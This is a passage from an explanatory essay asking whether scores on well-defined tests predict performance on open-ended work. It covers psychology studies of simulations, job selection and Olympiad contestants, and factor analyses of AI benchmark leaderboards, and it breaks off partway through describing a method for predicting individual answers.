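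Small samples add to the uncertainty. If random error has reduced the correlation to 0.25, a study of 40 people will find a statistically significant link only about one time in three. When such a study observes a correlation of 0.25, the margin of error runs from about −0.07 to 0.52. Correcting for unreliability widens that range to between −0.12 and 0.95, which allows anything from no link to a nearly perfect one.

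A narrow range of ability has a similar effect. Height helps in basketball, but it predicts much less about who will play best among professionals, because nearly all of them are tall. Similarly, many psychology studies recruit university students, who have already been selected by exams. If ability varies only half as much among the people in a study as in the general population, a correlation of 0.46 falls to about 0.25 even without random error. With the reliabilities above, the researchers would see 0.14 or less, and with 40 people they would probably report finding no relationship.

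Süß and Kretzschmar add that researchers can miss a link by measuring intelligence too broadly. A general intelligence score combines reasoning with abilities such as memory and speed at simple tasks, which may not help much in running a factory. In their factory study, reasoning correlated with success at 0.34, speed at 0.08 and memory at −0.03. The general score, which combined these three with creativity, correlated at 0.22.

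### What later studies found

In that study, 137 students from Berlin high schools managed a simulated shirt factory called Tailorshop, which has 27 variables, ten of which the player controls. Each student ran the factory for twelve simulated months, then again under different economic conditions. The score was the factory's total assets at the end. Results on the two runs correlated at 0.67, so the scores were fairly reliable. Süß and Kretzschmar also had 152 university students manage five forests in a simulation with 85 variables and invented names for the trees and pests. Reasoning again correlated with success at 0.34.

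The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis, *Complex problem solving and intelligence* (Stadler, Becker and colleagues, 2015). It pooled 47 studies with 13,740 participants and found an average correlation of 0.43 between intelligence and complex problem solving. The correlation varied considerably with the type of simulation. Some studies used realistic simulations like Tailorshop, while others used a set of much smaller artificial systems, each taking about five minutes.

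| What researchers compared | Correlation | How often the bet on the better scorer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and all types of simulation | 0.43 | 64% |
| Intelligence and small artificial systems | 0.58 | 70% |
| Intelligence and realistic simulations | 0.34 | 61% |

The pooled result suggests that Dörner's early conclusion was wrong, at least as a general claim. People who score higher on intelligence tests, which consist of well-defined problems, also tend to do better at running simulations. But the link is weakest for the simulations that most resemble real life, for two possible reasons.

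Random error probably accounts for part of the gap, since a set of small systems gives many scores for each person and a realistic simulation often gives only one. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Altmann (2020), in *Problem-Solving and Intelligence*, give the correlation for small systems as 0.72 after correction for unreliability. In the Berlin study, the two Tailorshop runs correlated at 0.67, and reasoning scores a year apart correlated at 0.90. If the underlying correlation for realistic simulations were also 0.72, that much random error would reduce the observed correlation for a single run to about 0.56. For it to fall to 0.34, the reliability of a run would have to be only about 0.25.

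The other possible reason is that the small systems are more like intelligence tests. In MicroDYN, a widely used set, a player might work out how several training methods affect a handball team and then use them to reach a stated target. Süß and Kretzschmar point out that a player can fully explore any of these systems by changing one thing at a time, which would not be enough in a realistic simulation with delayed effects and side effects. Hambrick and colleagues describe a study of 227 German university students in which MicroDYN scores were about as closely related to general intelligence as scores on an ordinary part of an intelligence test. A high correlation between two sets of well-defined problems is not much evidence about ill-structured tasks.

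People also do better in realistic simulations when they already know the subject. In the Berlin study, general knowledge of economics correlated with success at 0.36, and what students knew about the factory before they took charge of it correlated at 0.51, more than reasoning did. Once Süß and Kretzschmar allowed for knowledge, reasoning had no significant direct effect. It seemed to help mainly because students who reasoned well had learned more about how the factory worked. This agrees with the astronomy study, where knowledge of the subject predicted both kinds of score. In the forestry simulation, where the invented names made outside knowledge nearly useless, general knowledge of forestry had no significant link with success.

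Researchers disagree about which type of simulation is the better measure. One team compared them directly and argued that small systems predicted school grades better than Tailorshop did. In *When Less Is Less* (2017), Funke, Fischer and Holt objected that the comparison was unfair because it set 28 small tasks against a single run of Tailorshop. *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility* argues more generally that researchers seeking reliable scores have moved towards simpler tasks, which may no longer measure the ability they were interested in.

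Even the realistic simulations have a fixed definition of success, which many ill-structured tasks lack. A computer can score Tailorshop because success is defined as total assets after twelve months. Süß and Kretzschmar acknowledge that researchers need a well-defined goal to compare people in a standard way, although people seldom have a single clear goal in real life. If the goal is left vague, the score may not match what the player was trying to do. A player who keeps every worker on through a slump will finish with less money, and the computer will score this as poor management. The correlation of 0.34 comes from tasks with hidden information and complicated consequences, so it is much weaker evidence about tasks where people disagree over what success is.

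### Rank across many tasks

A correlation of 0.43 is useful for comparing groups or people with very different scores, but not for choosing between two similar candidates. If two people are picked at random, the one with the higher intelligence test score will do better on the other kind of problem 64% of the time. This rises to about 75% if one scored higher than 84% of people on the intelligence test and the other scored higher than only 16%.

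There is little good evidence that performance on one ill-structured task predicts performance on another much better than an intelligence test does. Süß and Kretzschmar describe a study in which university students ran three realistic simulations: Tailorshop, a power plant and a high-technology company. Success in one correlated with success in another at only 0.22 to 0.38, about the same as the correlation between reasoning and Tailorshop performance. The reliability of each simulation was substantially higher, so random error did not explain the low correlations. Much of what made someone good at running the power plant apparently did not help with the other two simulations.

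The researchers then estimated what success in all three simulations had in common. Scores on an intelligence test that included reasoning and creativity accounted for almost all of it. Such a test might therefore predict a person's average over many different simulations quite well, but predict their result in any single one poorly. If this holds for ill-structured tasks in general, a low correlation with one task is weaker evidence against the test than it seems, because other measures of general ability may not do much better. However, this is one study of students, and a computer could calculate the score in all three simulations.

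### Why these studies can't show transfer

As with AI models, matching ranks don't prove transfer, since good schooling or a habit of working hard could improve both abilities. A correlation of zero would not rule out transfer either. If a mathematics course raised every student's Tailorshop score by ten points, the students' ranking would stay the same, and so would the correlation between mathematics and management. A researcher would need a controlled experiment to detect the improvement.

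## Whether test scores predict people's later work

Laboratory tasks last minutes or hours and a computer usually scores them, but a job lasts years and nobody gives the worker a complete list of what counts as doing it well. Employers have tested applicants with well-defined problems for about a century, so psychologists can check whether the people who solved them later did good work. A test's predictive validity is the correlation between its scores and a later outcome such as job performance.

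### Mental ability tests and job performance

The best-known estimate of the correlation between mental ability test scores and job performance is 0.51, from Schmidt and Hunter's *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998). At that correlation, an employer who takes two applicants at random and hires the higher scorer gets the better worker 67% of the time. The 0.51 estimate comes from a study for the US Department of Labor that covered more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs.

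In that study, validity rose with the complexity of the job, from 0.23 for unskilled jobs to 0.40 for semi-skilled jobs, 0.51 for jobs of medium complexity and 0.58 for professional and managerial jobs. This pattern is only weak evidence that the tests predict performance on ill-structured work. Managers deal with vaguer goals than packers do, so we would expect validity to fall as complexity rises if the tests measured a skill that helped only with well-defined problems. But a complex job can also consist largely of hard, well-defined problems, as an actuary's does.

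Nobody observed a correlation of 0.51, however. Researchers reach such figures by correcting a lower raw correlation twice, first for random error and then for the narrow range of ability among people who already have the job. The first correction covers only the measure of performance, usually a supervisor's rating, and not the test. If U is the spread of scores among applicants divided by the spread among employees, a standard formula turns a correlation r into:

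rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

Suppose test scores and ratings correlate at 0.25 and the ratings have a reliability of 0.6. The first correction gives 0.25/√0.6, or about 0.32. The result of the second depends on how much wider the applicants' scores spread:

| Extra spread among applicants | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.32 |
| 6% | 0.34 |
| 16% | 0.37 |
| 49% | 0.45 |

In 2022, the psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues cut the estimate for ability tests to 0.31, arguing that researchers had been making the second correction far too large. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. In about 80% of validity studies, researchers test current employees who were hired on other grounds. These employees' scores should vary almost as widely as applicants' scores. But researchers usually took the correction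 from the remaining studies, where the employer may have used the test to reject low scorers, and applied it to every study.

*A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, by Sackett, Berry and colleagues, describes a further problem with the Labor Department data. Hunter had no scores for applicants, so he used the spread of scores among workers in all the jobs pooled together, which was about 50% wider than the spread within a typical job. When Sackett and colleagues repeated the method on a newer set of about 38,000 people and adjusted for the pooling, the difference was 6%. A later reanalysis of the older studies implies a difference of about 16%.

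Critics reply that ability tests show similar raw correlations whether researchers test applicants or existing staff, which suggests that the range of scores is similarly narrowed in both groups. Sackett and colleagues cite a 1984 review that separated the studies more finely. The raw correlation was 0.34 for existing staff, 0.30 for applicants whose employer ignored the test and 0.26 for applicants whose employer used it. One would expect this order if hiring by the test narrows the range, so Sackett and colleagues seem to be right on this point. The true figure for the older data may still be a little above 0.31, since Sackett and colleagues made no correction where they lacked the information for one.

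Newer studies give a lower figure. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found a raw correlation of 0.16 between test scores and job performance, or 0.22 after correction. At 0.22, the higher scorer of two applicants would be the better worker 57% of the time. Sackett and colleagues relay a suggestion that the correlation fell because manufacturing has shrunk and teamwork now matters more. In *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, Cucina and Hayes call this paradoxical, because jobs have become more complex and tests should predict performance better in complex jobs.

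### Interviews, work samples and supervisors' ratings

Employers can also ask every applicant the same planned questions (a structured interview), test their knowledge of the job, or have them do a piece of it (a work sample). The revised estimates changed the order of these methods:

| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Middle 80% of settings, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
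| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.57 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| Mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.39 |

Sackett and colleagues conclude that job-specific methods tend to predict job performance better than general ones. Work samples have only a very small advantage, though, and suit only applicants who already know the job. Job knowledge tests, which also consist of well-defined problems, predict performance better than work samples do. Similarly, in the simulated shirt factory, knowledge of the business predicted success better than reasoning did.

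An ability test also adds little once an employer has several other measures. Under the new estimates, dropping it from a set of six methods lowers their joint validity from 0.61 to 0.56, compared with a drop from 0.66 to 0.46 under the older estimates.

All these figures depend on what researchers count as performance. Cucina and Hayes point out that tests predict work simulations far better than they predict supervisors' ratings. After corrections, quantitative reasoning tests correlated at 0.62 with simulations and 0.31 with ratings, and verbal reasoning tests at 0.51 and 0.23. Cucina and Hayes blame the ratings for this gap, because supervisors see only part of the work and have biases. Sackett and colleagues accept that their conclusions cover only ratings.

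But the ratings may also reflect something that the simulations omit. A simulation uses tasks and scoring set in advance, while a rating can also reflect how someone chose what to work on, dealt with colleagues and behaved when nobody was watching. Sackett and colleagues describe army research in which soldiers repaired a broken radio while an observer ticked off each correct step. That test measures what a soldier can do with full effort for an hour, while a year's rating also depends on how hard the soldier usually works. So ability tests may predict the checkable part of a job much better than the whole job. The data can't separate this explanation from biased ratings, because nobody has a perfect measure of the whole job.

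Researchers still disagree about whether employers should use ability tests. Woods and Patterson (2024), in *A critical review of the use of cognitive ability testing for selection*, propose that employers stop using them for graduate and senior professional jobs. Several of Sackett's critics joined Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, to argue for keeping them.

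### Young mathematicians and their careers

Research leaves a better public record than most jobs. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed the 4,710 people who last competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, between 1981 and 2000. Contestants try six problems worth a total of 42 points. Every problem has a known solution, and contestants have only hours to find one, without books or help. A research mathematician has to decide what is worth proving, may work on it for years and can't be sure that a proof exists.

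Even so, contestants with higher scores were more likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics, and they published more and received more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted these outcomes especially well. Gold medallists were fifty times as likely as people with doctorates from the ten leading departments to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Comparing contestants with each other is more useful for prediction, because they were all keen on mathematics and their range of ability was narrow.

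Scores alone did not determine later research output. Contestants from low-income countries went on to produce 34% fewer publications and receive 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score. A high score might also help a career directly, by raising a pupil's confidence or helping them get into a better university.

Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024), in *Finding Young Einsteins*, extended the question to five science Olympiads and 126 major scientific prizes. One in 56 gold medallists in mathematics had won a major prize, against one in 862 graduates of Caltech, the most successful university in the comparison. A scholarship committee could use a signal that strong, although nearly all of those medallists had not won such a prize.

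The link between Olympiads and later prizes also depended heavily on the subject. Former mathematics contestants won 82% of the prizes that went to former Olympiad contestants, including 11 outside mathematics. Former informatics contestants won ten, physics contestants nine, chemistry contestants one and biology contestants none. The biology contest began in 1990, but the informatics contest began only a year earlier, so timing can't explain much of the difference between those two. One possible reason why mathematics leads is that its research, like the contest, ends in a proof that other people can check.

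The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in 1971, followed a less exclusive group. American children of about 12 or 13 took the mathematics section of the SAT, a university entrance test. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) reports on 1,650 of those who had been in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning. Together they had 681 patents and 7,572 refereed articles. About 4% had tenure at a major research university, and 2.3% were top executives at well-known or very large companies.

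Universities select students by test scores, so high scorers' later success could come partly from the universities they got into. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008), in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, partly addressed this objection by comparing 1,586 participants with others who had the same level of degree. Within each level, those who had scored higher as children were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication, even though everyone had scored in the top 1%.

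Agarwal and colleagues cite research on an intelligence test that the Finnish army gives its recruits. Scoring in the top tenth raised the chance of becoming an inventor by two or three percentage points, when the average chance was 1%. A high score can therefore make a rare achievement, such as patenting an invention, several times more likely, even though nearly everyone with that score will never achieve it.

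### How hiring can reverse a correlation

Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, said in a lecture that winning programming contests was associated with worse job performance at the company. He suggested that contest winners were used to solving problems quickly and moving on, while the job rewarded people who worked slowly and made sure things were right. Contest problems are among the most well-defined in programming, so his remark looks like direct evidence against the idea that success on well-defined problems predicts competence at work.

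But hiring alone can produce such a pattern. Suppose a firm has 1,000 applicants, of whom one in five has won contests and one in five is a careful engineer. The two traits are independent, so contest winners are careful as often as everyone else. The firm hires everyone who has at least one of the traits.

| | Careful | Not careful |
|---|---|---|
| Contest winner | 40 hired | 160 hired |
| Not a winner | 160 hired | 640 rejected |

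The firm turned away everyone who was neither a contest winner nor careful, so everyone it hired without a contest win is careful. Only 20% of the contest winners it hired are careful. Someone who looked only at the staff would wrongly conclude that contests make engineers less careful.

Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, and it doesn't require such an extreme rule. *Berkson's paradox* (2015) describes a hypothetical university that scores applicants from 0 to 100 on contests and on job performance, and admits those whose total is at least 150. If the scores are independent and evenly spread, their correlation among those admitted is −0.5. The effect can also reverse a real positive correlation. In simulations for *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good* (2015), contest skill and job skill had a slight positive correlation among all programmers.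 Among a simulated firm's staff, the correlation stayed positive when the firm weighed the two skills sensibly in hiring, but turned negative when it gave contests too much weight.

Google probably did give contest results too much weight. Bartholomew Furrow, a former engineering lead for Google's own programming contest, recalls getting an internship there after one phone interview, with a physics degree, a good contest result and no experience. *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers* (Furrow, 2017) describes other faults in the study behind Norvig's remark. The study counted anyone who listed a contest on a CV, however badly they had done. It also used a machine-learning model with many overlapping features, so nobody could read the score for a single feature as that feature's effect. Norvig later said that the correlation had held in a small first data set and disappeared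 when Google collected more, which leaves little of the original claim. Even if contest results and job performance are uncorrelated among Google's staff, they may be correlated among applicants, because selection can hide a positive correlation as well as reverse it.

### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments score people's answers to open questions. In a series that began in 2011 with funding from the US intelligence agencies, the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers asked volunteers to estimate the probability of political and economic events, such as a leader losing office by a certain date. The volunteers had to work out for themselves which facts mattered, and the outcome could be months away. But the organisers worded each question so that people would agree on whether the event had happened.

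They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers et al., 2015) examined more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events over two years. The same people tended to do well throughout, so the scores reflected a real skill. Those who did better on reasoning tests were more accurate, but the correlation was only about 0.2. Political knowledge, open-mindedness, training in probability, working in a team and frequent updating of forecasts also helped. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Gardner report that commitment to updating one's beliefs and improving oneself predicted becoming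 a top forecaster about three times as strongly as intelligence did.

The volunteers had outscored about 70% of the public on tests of intelligence and knowledge, so the link between intelligence and forecasting accuracy would probably be stronger in a more varied group. The result still bears on the dispute over supervisors' ratings, because Brier scores don't depend on supervisors' opinions, yet intelligence predicted them about as weakly as it predicts ratings in recent studies. Bad ratings are therefore unlikely to be the only reason tests predict open-ended work modestly.

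### Whether training one skill improves others

Even if high scorers do better work, practising for the test may not make anyone better at the work. For example, strong chess players tend to reason somewhat better than weak ones, with a correlation of 0.24 between chess skill and reasoning in *The Relationship Between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne et al., 2016). This could be because chess trains the mind, or because people who reason well become better players.

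The psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed the experiments that could distinguish between these explanations. In a 2016 review of 24 studies of chess lessons in schools, they found that pupils who took the lessons improved by about a third of a standard deviation more than other pupils on tests of thinking and school subjects. Very few of the studies gave the other pupils a new activity too, so excitement about doing something new could explain the gain. In their 2020 review of 54 studies of music training, the average benefit was small, and it was almost zero in studies that assigned children at random and gave the comparison group another activity.

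Working memory training had a similar result. Sala and Gobet (2017) found that children gained nearly half a standard deviation on memory tasks like the ones in the training (near transfer), but only about an eighth of a standard deviation on other skills such as reasoning and mathematics (far transfer). Far transfer was closer to zero in better-controlled studies.

Those results concern narrow training that usually lasts weeks or months. A broad education seems to do more. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, combined data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of schooling raises intelligence test scores by one to five points, on a scale where the average is 100. It is harder to establish whether such gains improve people's later work, since better-educated people also get better jobs.

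### From people to AI models

The correlation between people's test scores and their later work depends on how people acquire their skills. A 17-year-old Olympiad gold medallist has also spent years talking to people, misjudging situations and living with the consequences. The Olympiad tests none of this, but a university that admits the medallist can assume most of it. A model can reach the same score without that background, so its score is weaker evidence about abilities the contest doesn't test.

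The amount of practice also varies more among models than among people. No pupil has time to attempt a million contest problems, and contestants who reach the same level have usually done broadly similar amounts of practice. One developer can train a model on millions of attempts at automatically checked problems, while another may do hardly any such training. Skill specific to checkable tasks can therefore vary far more among models, which makes scores a poorer guide to general ability in models than in people.

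The discouraging results on chess and music may not apply to models either. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, practice on competition mathematics greatly improved a small model's open-ended chat, while chess lessons seem to help children much less with other tasks. Models could therefore gain more from narrow practice than people do, even while their scores make them look more capable at other tasks than they are.

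Employers know how well ability tests predict job performance because generations of workers have taken them and then done the job. There is no comparable record for a new model, and records of older models become less informative each time developers change their training methods.

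## Correlations among benchmarks across many AI models

New models have no track record at work, but hundreds of models have been scored on the same benchmarks. Leaderboards publish the scores side by side, so researchers can analyse them much as psychologists analyse the test results of a large group of people. If the models that do best on exam questions also do best on benchmarks that imitate paid work, exam scores are at least a guide to how models rank on work-like tasks.

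### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis, which grew out of Spearman's work on children's school results, estimates how many separate abilities lie behind a set of scores. For AI models it works like this:

1. The researcher makes a table with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark.
2. Benchmarks use different units, so the researcher rescales every column to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
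3. A program calculates the correlation between every pair of columns.
4. It then looks for a hidden score for each model, called a factor, that would account for those correlations. It assumes that a benchmark score is the factor multiplied by a fixed number (the benchmark's loading), plus a remainder that no other benchmark shares.
5. If one factor leaves too much unexplained, the program adds a second, then a third. A common rule is to stop when the next factor would explain no more than a factor found in random numbers.

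With a single factor, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Suppose tests of mathematics, physics, customer service and banking have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Mathematics and physics should correlate at 0.72, and customer service and banking at 0.42. If customer service and banking instead correlate at 0.8 while all the other correlations fit, they must share something that requires a second factor.

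A factor summarizes correlations among benchmark scores and need not correspond to anything inside the models. Twenty unrelated improvements would produce the same pattern as one general ability if they always occurred together.

### One dominant factor

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed the 6 July 2026 version of a leaderboard run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Each row was one model at one reasoning setting, so the same model could fill several rows. Zhu kept 421 of these configurations and twelve benchmarks. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had a score on every benchmark.

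Eight of the benchmarks test skills such as answering graduate-level science questions, solving physics problems, writing scientific code and following instructions. Zhu calls the other four "economic" because they imitate paid work. One of them is *GDPval*, whose tasks Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built from the work of experienced professionals.

| Economic benchmark | What the model does | What decides the score |
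|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Produces a piece of professional work | Head-to-head comparisons with other models' work |
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 | Completes computing tasks by typing commands | Share of tasks passed |
| τ²-Bench | Serves a simulated customer, using software tools | Whether the final records match the correct ones |
| τ³-Banking | Handles banking requests, using a large set of documents | Whether the final records match the correct ones |

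Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the average rank correlation was 0.79. At that correlation, of two randomly chosen models, the one that scores higher on one benchmark also scores higher on another about 79% of the time. The economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as they did with each other.

Under the stopping rule that Zhu had fixed in advance, there was only one factor, so the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. A single factor would account for all the shared variance by definition, so Zhu extracted three to measure how dominant the first was. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks had in common.

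In the three-factor version, all four benchmarks did have their highest loadings on the same factor. But a general knowledge test that penalises made-up answers also had a high loading on that factor (0.69), higher than τ³-Banking (0.54) or τ²-Bench (0.50), so the factor does not represent an ability specific to paid work.

### Predicting one benchmark from the others

Zhu also tried to predict scores on each economic benchmark from scores on the other eleven. Zhu fitted the prediction formula to four-fifths of the configurations and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every configuration had been used for testing.

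| Information used for the prediction | Variance explained in economic scores |
|---|---|
| Release date and model size | 46% |
| Plain average of the other eleven scores | 77% |
| Three factors from the other eleven scores | 81% |

Explaining 77% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.88. Someone who knew only two models' averages on the other benchmarks could pick the better one on the hidden benchmark about 84% of the time. That is far more accurate than anything psychologists have achieved when using intelligence tests to predict how well people run simulated factories. Oddly, the first factor explained only 11%, so the results support summarizing a model by its plain average rather than by that factor.

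The gain from 77% to 81% is less secure because it appeared only with linear methods, which multiply each input by a weight and add the results. With tree-based methods, which sort models through a series of yes-or-no questions about their scores, using three factors made the predictions much worse. On a scale where always guessing the average gives an error of 1, the error rose by 0.23 with one tree-based method and 0.18 with another, but fell by 0.037 with the best linear method. The linear result deserves more trust, because the tree-based methods were already less accurate and 96 rows is not much data for them. Still, a small gain that becomes a loss under other methods is weak evidence that the benchmarks measure several abilities. The academic benchmarks showed a similar gain, so it has little to do with economic work in particular.

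A more serious weakness is that the eleven predictors included the other three economic benchmarks. For example, a prediction for τ³-Banking could draw on τ²-Bench, which belongs to the same family. Hiding all four at once would show how well academic tests alone predict the work-like ones, but Zhu acknowledges not having done this. The figure would probably still be high because the two groups correlate strongly, but it can't be determined from these results.

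### The trend that all benchmarks share

Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, which can make two benchmarks look more closely related than they are. Similarly, shoe size and reading ability rise together among schoolchildren because both increase with age, but children with large feet for their age are no better at reading. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half the variation in the first factor (R² = 0.505, equivalent to a correlation of 0.71).

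A partial correlation estimates how strongly two scores would correlate among models with the same release date. If the benchmarks correlate with each other at r, and with release date at a and b, it is:

(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.79, Zhu's average, and each correlates with release date at 0.7, roughly as the first factor does. Then:

(0.79 − 0.7 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.7²) = 0.30 / 0.51 ≈ 0.59

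For two models released on the same day, the one with the higher score on one benchmark would also have the higher score on the other about 70% of the time, compared with 79% when release dates are ignored. This estimate depends on how strongly scores on each benchmark correlate with release date. If both correlations were 0.89, release date would account for the entire correlation between the two benchmarks.

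Zhu also removed the linear effect of release date from every benchmark in the real data and repeated the factor analysis. The first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. Because there were so few configurations, the uncertainty interval for this 14.9-point drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so there may have been no drop. When Zhu kept only one row per model, the share fell by 24.1 points from a higher starting value of 90.2%.

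Newer models really are better, so the full correlation is the right one for predicting whether next year's models will beat this year's on both benchmarks. The partial correlation, which holds release date fixed, is the right one for a firm choosing between two models released this month, or for anyone who wants to know whether skill at one kind of task brings skill at the other. It still doesn't fully separate general ability from practice on checkable tasks, because the richest developer in any given month may be ahead on both.

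### Removing the effect of model size

Model size could play the same role as date. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined 4,395 models on 19 sets of multiple-choice questions about subjects ranging from logical formulas to sarcasm. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. The correlation between sets averaged 0.64, but it was 0.93 between two sets that both involved recalling facts from a list and only 0.11 between questions about sport and puzzles about who is lying.

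One factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance, and nearly half the variation in that factor was associated with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. When Kearns then subtracted the score expected for a model's size from each of its scores, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains a good part of the agreement between these tests, but among models of similar size, those that do well on one test still tend to do well on the others.

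Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is essentially a stand-in for size, but the evidence for this is weaker. When Kearns added size to the factor analysis and also rescaled the scores to allow for S-shaped growth, the dominant factor broke up into factors with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. But rescaling without adding size produced almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the rescaling broke up the factor. In Zhu's data, a similar rescaling had the opposite effect and raised the first factor's share to 91.8%. The first factor's share depends too much on technical choices like this to show how many abilities a model has. The fall in the average correlation is easier to trust because it doesn't require choosing how many factors to extract.

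Kearns also tested how well scores on the other 18 sets predict performance on a hidden one. For each hidden set, he fitted the formula to the weakest 80% of models and applied it to the strongest 20%, which resembles forecasting better models from today's. Predictions from size alone had an average squared error of 3.56, compared with 1.16 for predictions from the factors behind the other scores. So benchmark scores contain information about strong models that size does not. Some predictions still failed badly. On the puzzles about lying, the error was about ten times as large for the strongest models as for the weaker ones used to fit the formula.

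### When commonsense scores do not carry over

Kearns's correlations range from 0.93 down to 0.11, so two benchmarks may disagree even though the average pair agrees. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, found many that disagree. They tested 23 openly available models from six families on four popular benchmarks of common sense, including HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They also tested the models on eight tasks that depend on the same sort of unstated knowledge, such as recognising sarcasm or understanding an indirect request.

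The commonsense benchmarks consistently predicted performance on only two of the eight tasks. In one, the model must work out what a character who has missed some event will wrongly believe. In the other, it must judge whether a sequence of physical actions could really happen. The correlation between the false-belief task and one benchmark reached 0.88. For most other tasks, the correlations were weak or depended on the scoring method, and some correlations with a task about implied meaning were negative.

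A developer who used these benchmarks to choose a model would often choose badly. On average, the top three models on a commonsense benchmark and the top three on a further task had at most about one model in common. A model's rank differed between the two by an average of six places out of 23. Random rankings would differ by 7.7 places on average, so the benchmarks predicted rank on the further tasks only a little better than chance.

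After Gevers and Daelemans allowed for model size, model family and scores on three unrelated benchmarks, no correlation remained statistically significant. But 23 models are too few for so many adjustments, so this doesn't show that general ability explains all the correlations. In a separate test, they predicted scores for a model family they had left out when fitting the formula. Adding the commonsense scores clearly improved the predictions for the same two tasks.

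Noise may explain some of the weak results, as it did in the early studies of people running simulated towns. One of the further tasks had only 31 questions, so a model that would get half of all such questions right could easily score anywhere from a third to two-thirds. The models were also older and mostly weaker than those in Zhu's table. But noise can't explain everything, because the benchmarks also failed to predict performance on the tasks their names suggest. Overall, benchmarks and tasks from the same area, such as social reasoning, were less closely related than those from different areas.

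Gevers and Daelemans also tested versions of the benchmarks that other researchers had cleaned up or reworded, but none was reliably better than the originals at predicting the further tasks. In one case, rewording reduced the correlation with the false-belief task from 0.88 to 0.35.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, make a similar criticism of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that many people treat as an intelligence test. Models that score higher on it do not consistently rank higher on LMArena, where users choose between two models' answers. Their evidence is a few charts without correlation coefficients, so it is hard to tell how weak the relationship is.

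### Tests for particular occupations

Tests that resemble a particular job might be a better guide to competence than general benchmarks, as job knowledge tests are for people. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) wrote tests for 43 of the occupations in GDPval. They had an AI model play a worker in each occupation and write requests that would save that worker time. A second, stronger model checked that the requests were realistic and answerable. Ten models then answered 50 requests per occupation, and an AI judge compared each answer with one from a reference model. Writing the requests cost less than $1,000, against an estimated $500,000 or more for GDPval.

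Within an occupation, these scores had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with the models' GDPval scores. In most comparisons the new tests predicted GDPval at least as well as general benchmarks did, although only seven of nine results were statistically significant. With only ten models, a correlation of 0.67 for a single occupation has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07 to 0.91. Averaging over 43 occupations doesn't remove this uncertainty, because the same ten models appear in all of them.

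Another result in the same paper may matter more. Wan and colleagues also tested AI models on 40 work activities, such as maintaining medical records, using AI-written requests. For 20 of these activities, they had a second test made from requests that real users had sent to chatbots.

| What the two tests had in common | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same kind of source (AI-written requests), but different activities | 0.86 |
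| The same activity, but different sources (AI-written and real requests) | 0.67 |

The rankings agreed more when the tests were made in the same way than when they covered the same work. Real requests are messier, which may add noise to the rankings and explain part of the gap. Even so, the result suggests that some of the agreement between benchmarks comes from how people build and grade them. If so, a high correlation between two similar-looking tests is a poor guide to how well either would predict performance on work in a different form.

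### Predicting individual answers

All these studies compare total scores, and they mostly concern rank. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to predict whether a model would get a particular question right, which comes closer to predicting level. Their method, ADeLe, works as follows:

1. The researchers define 18 scales for what a question can demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science or understanding other minds. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 and above.
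2. An AI model uses written guides to rate questions on every scale. A puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved in her absence might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.
3. The model under study answers the questions, and an automatic process marks the answers right or wrong.
4. A program learns how the model's chance of success depends on the ratings.
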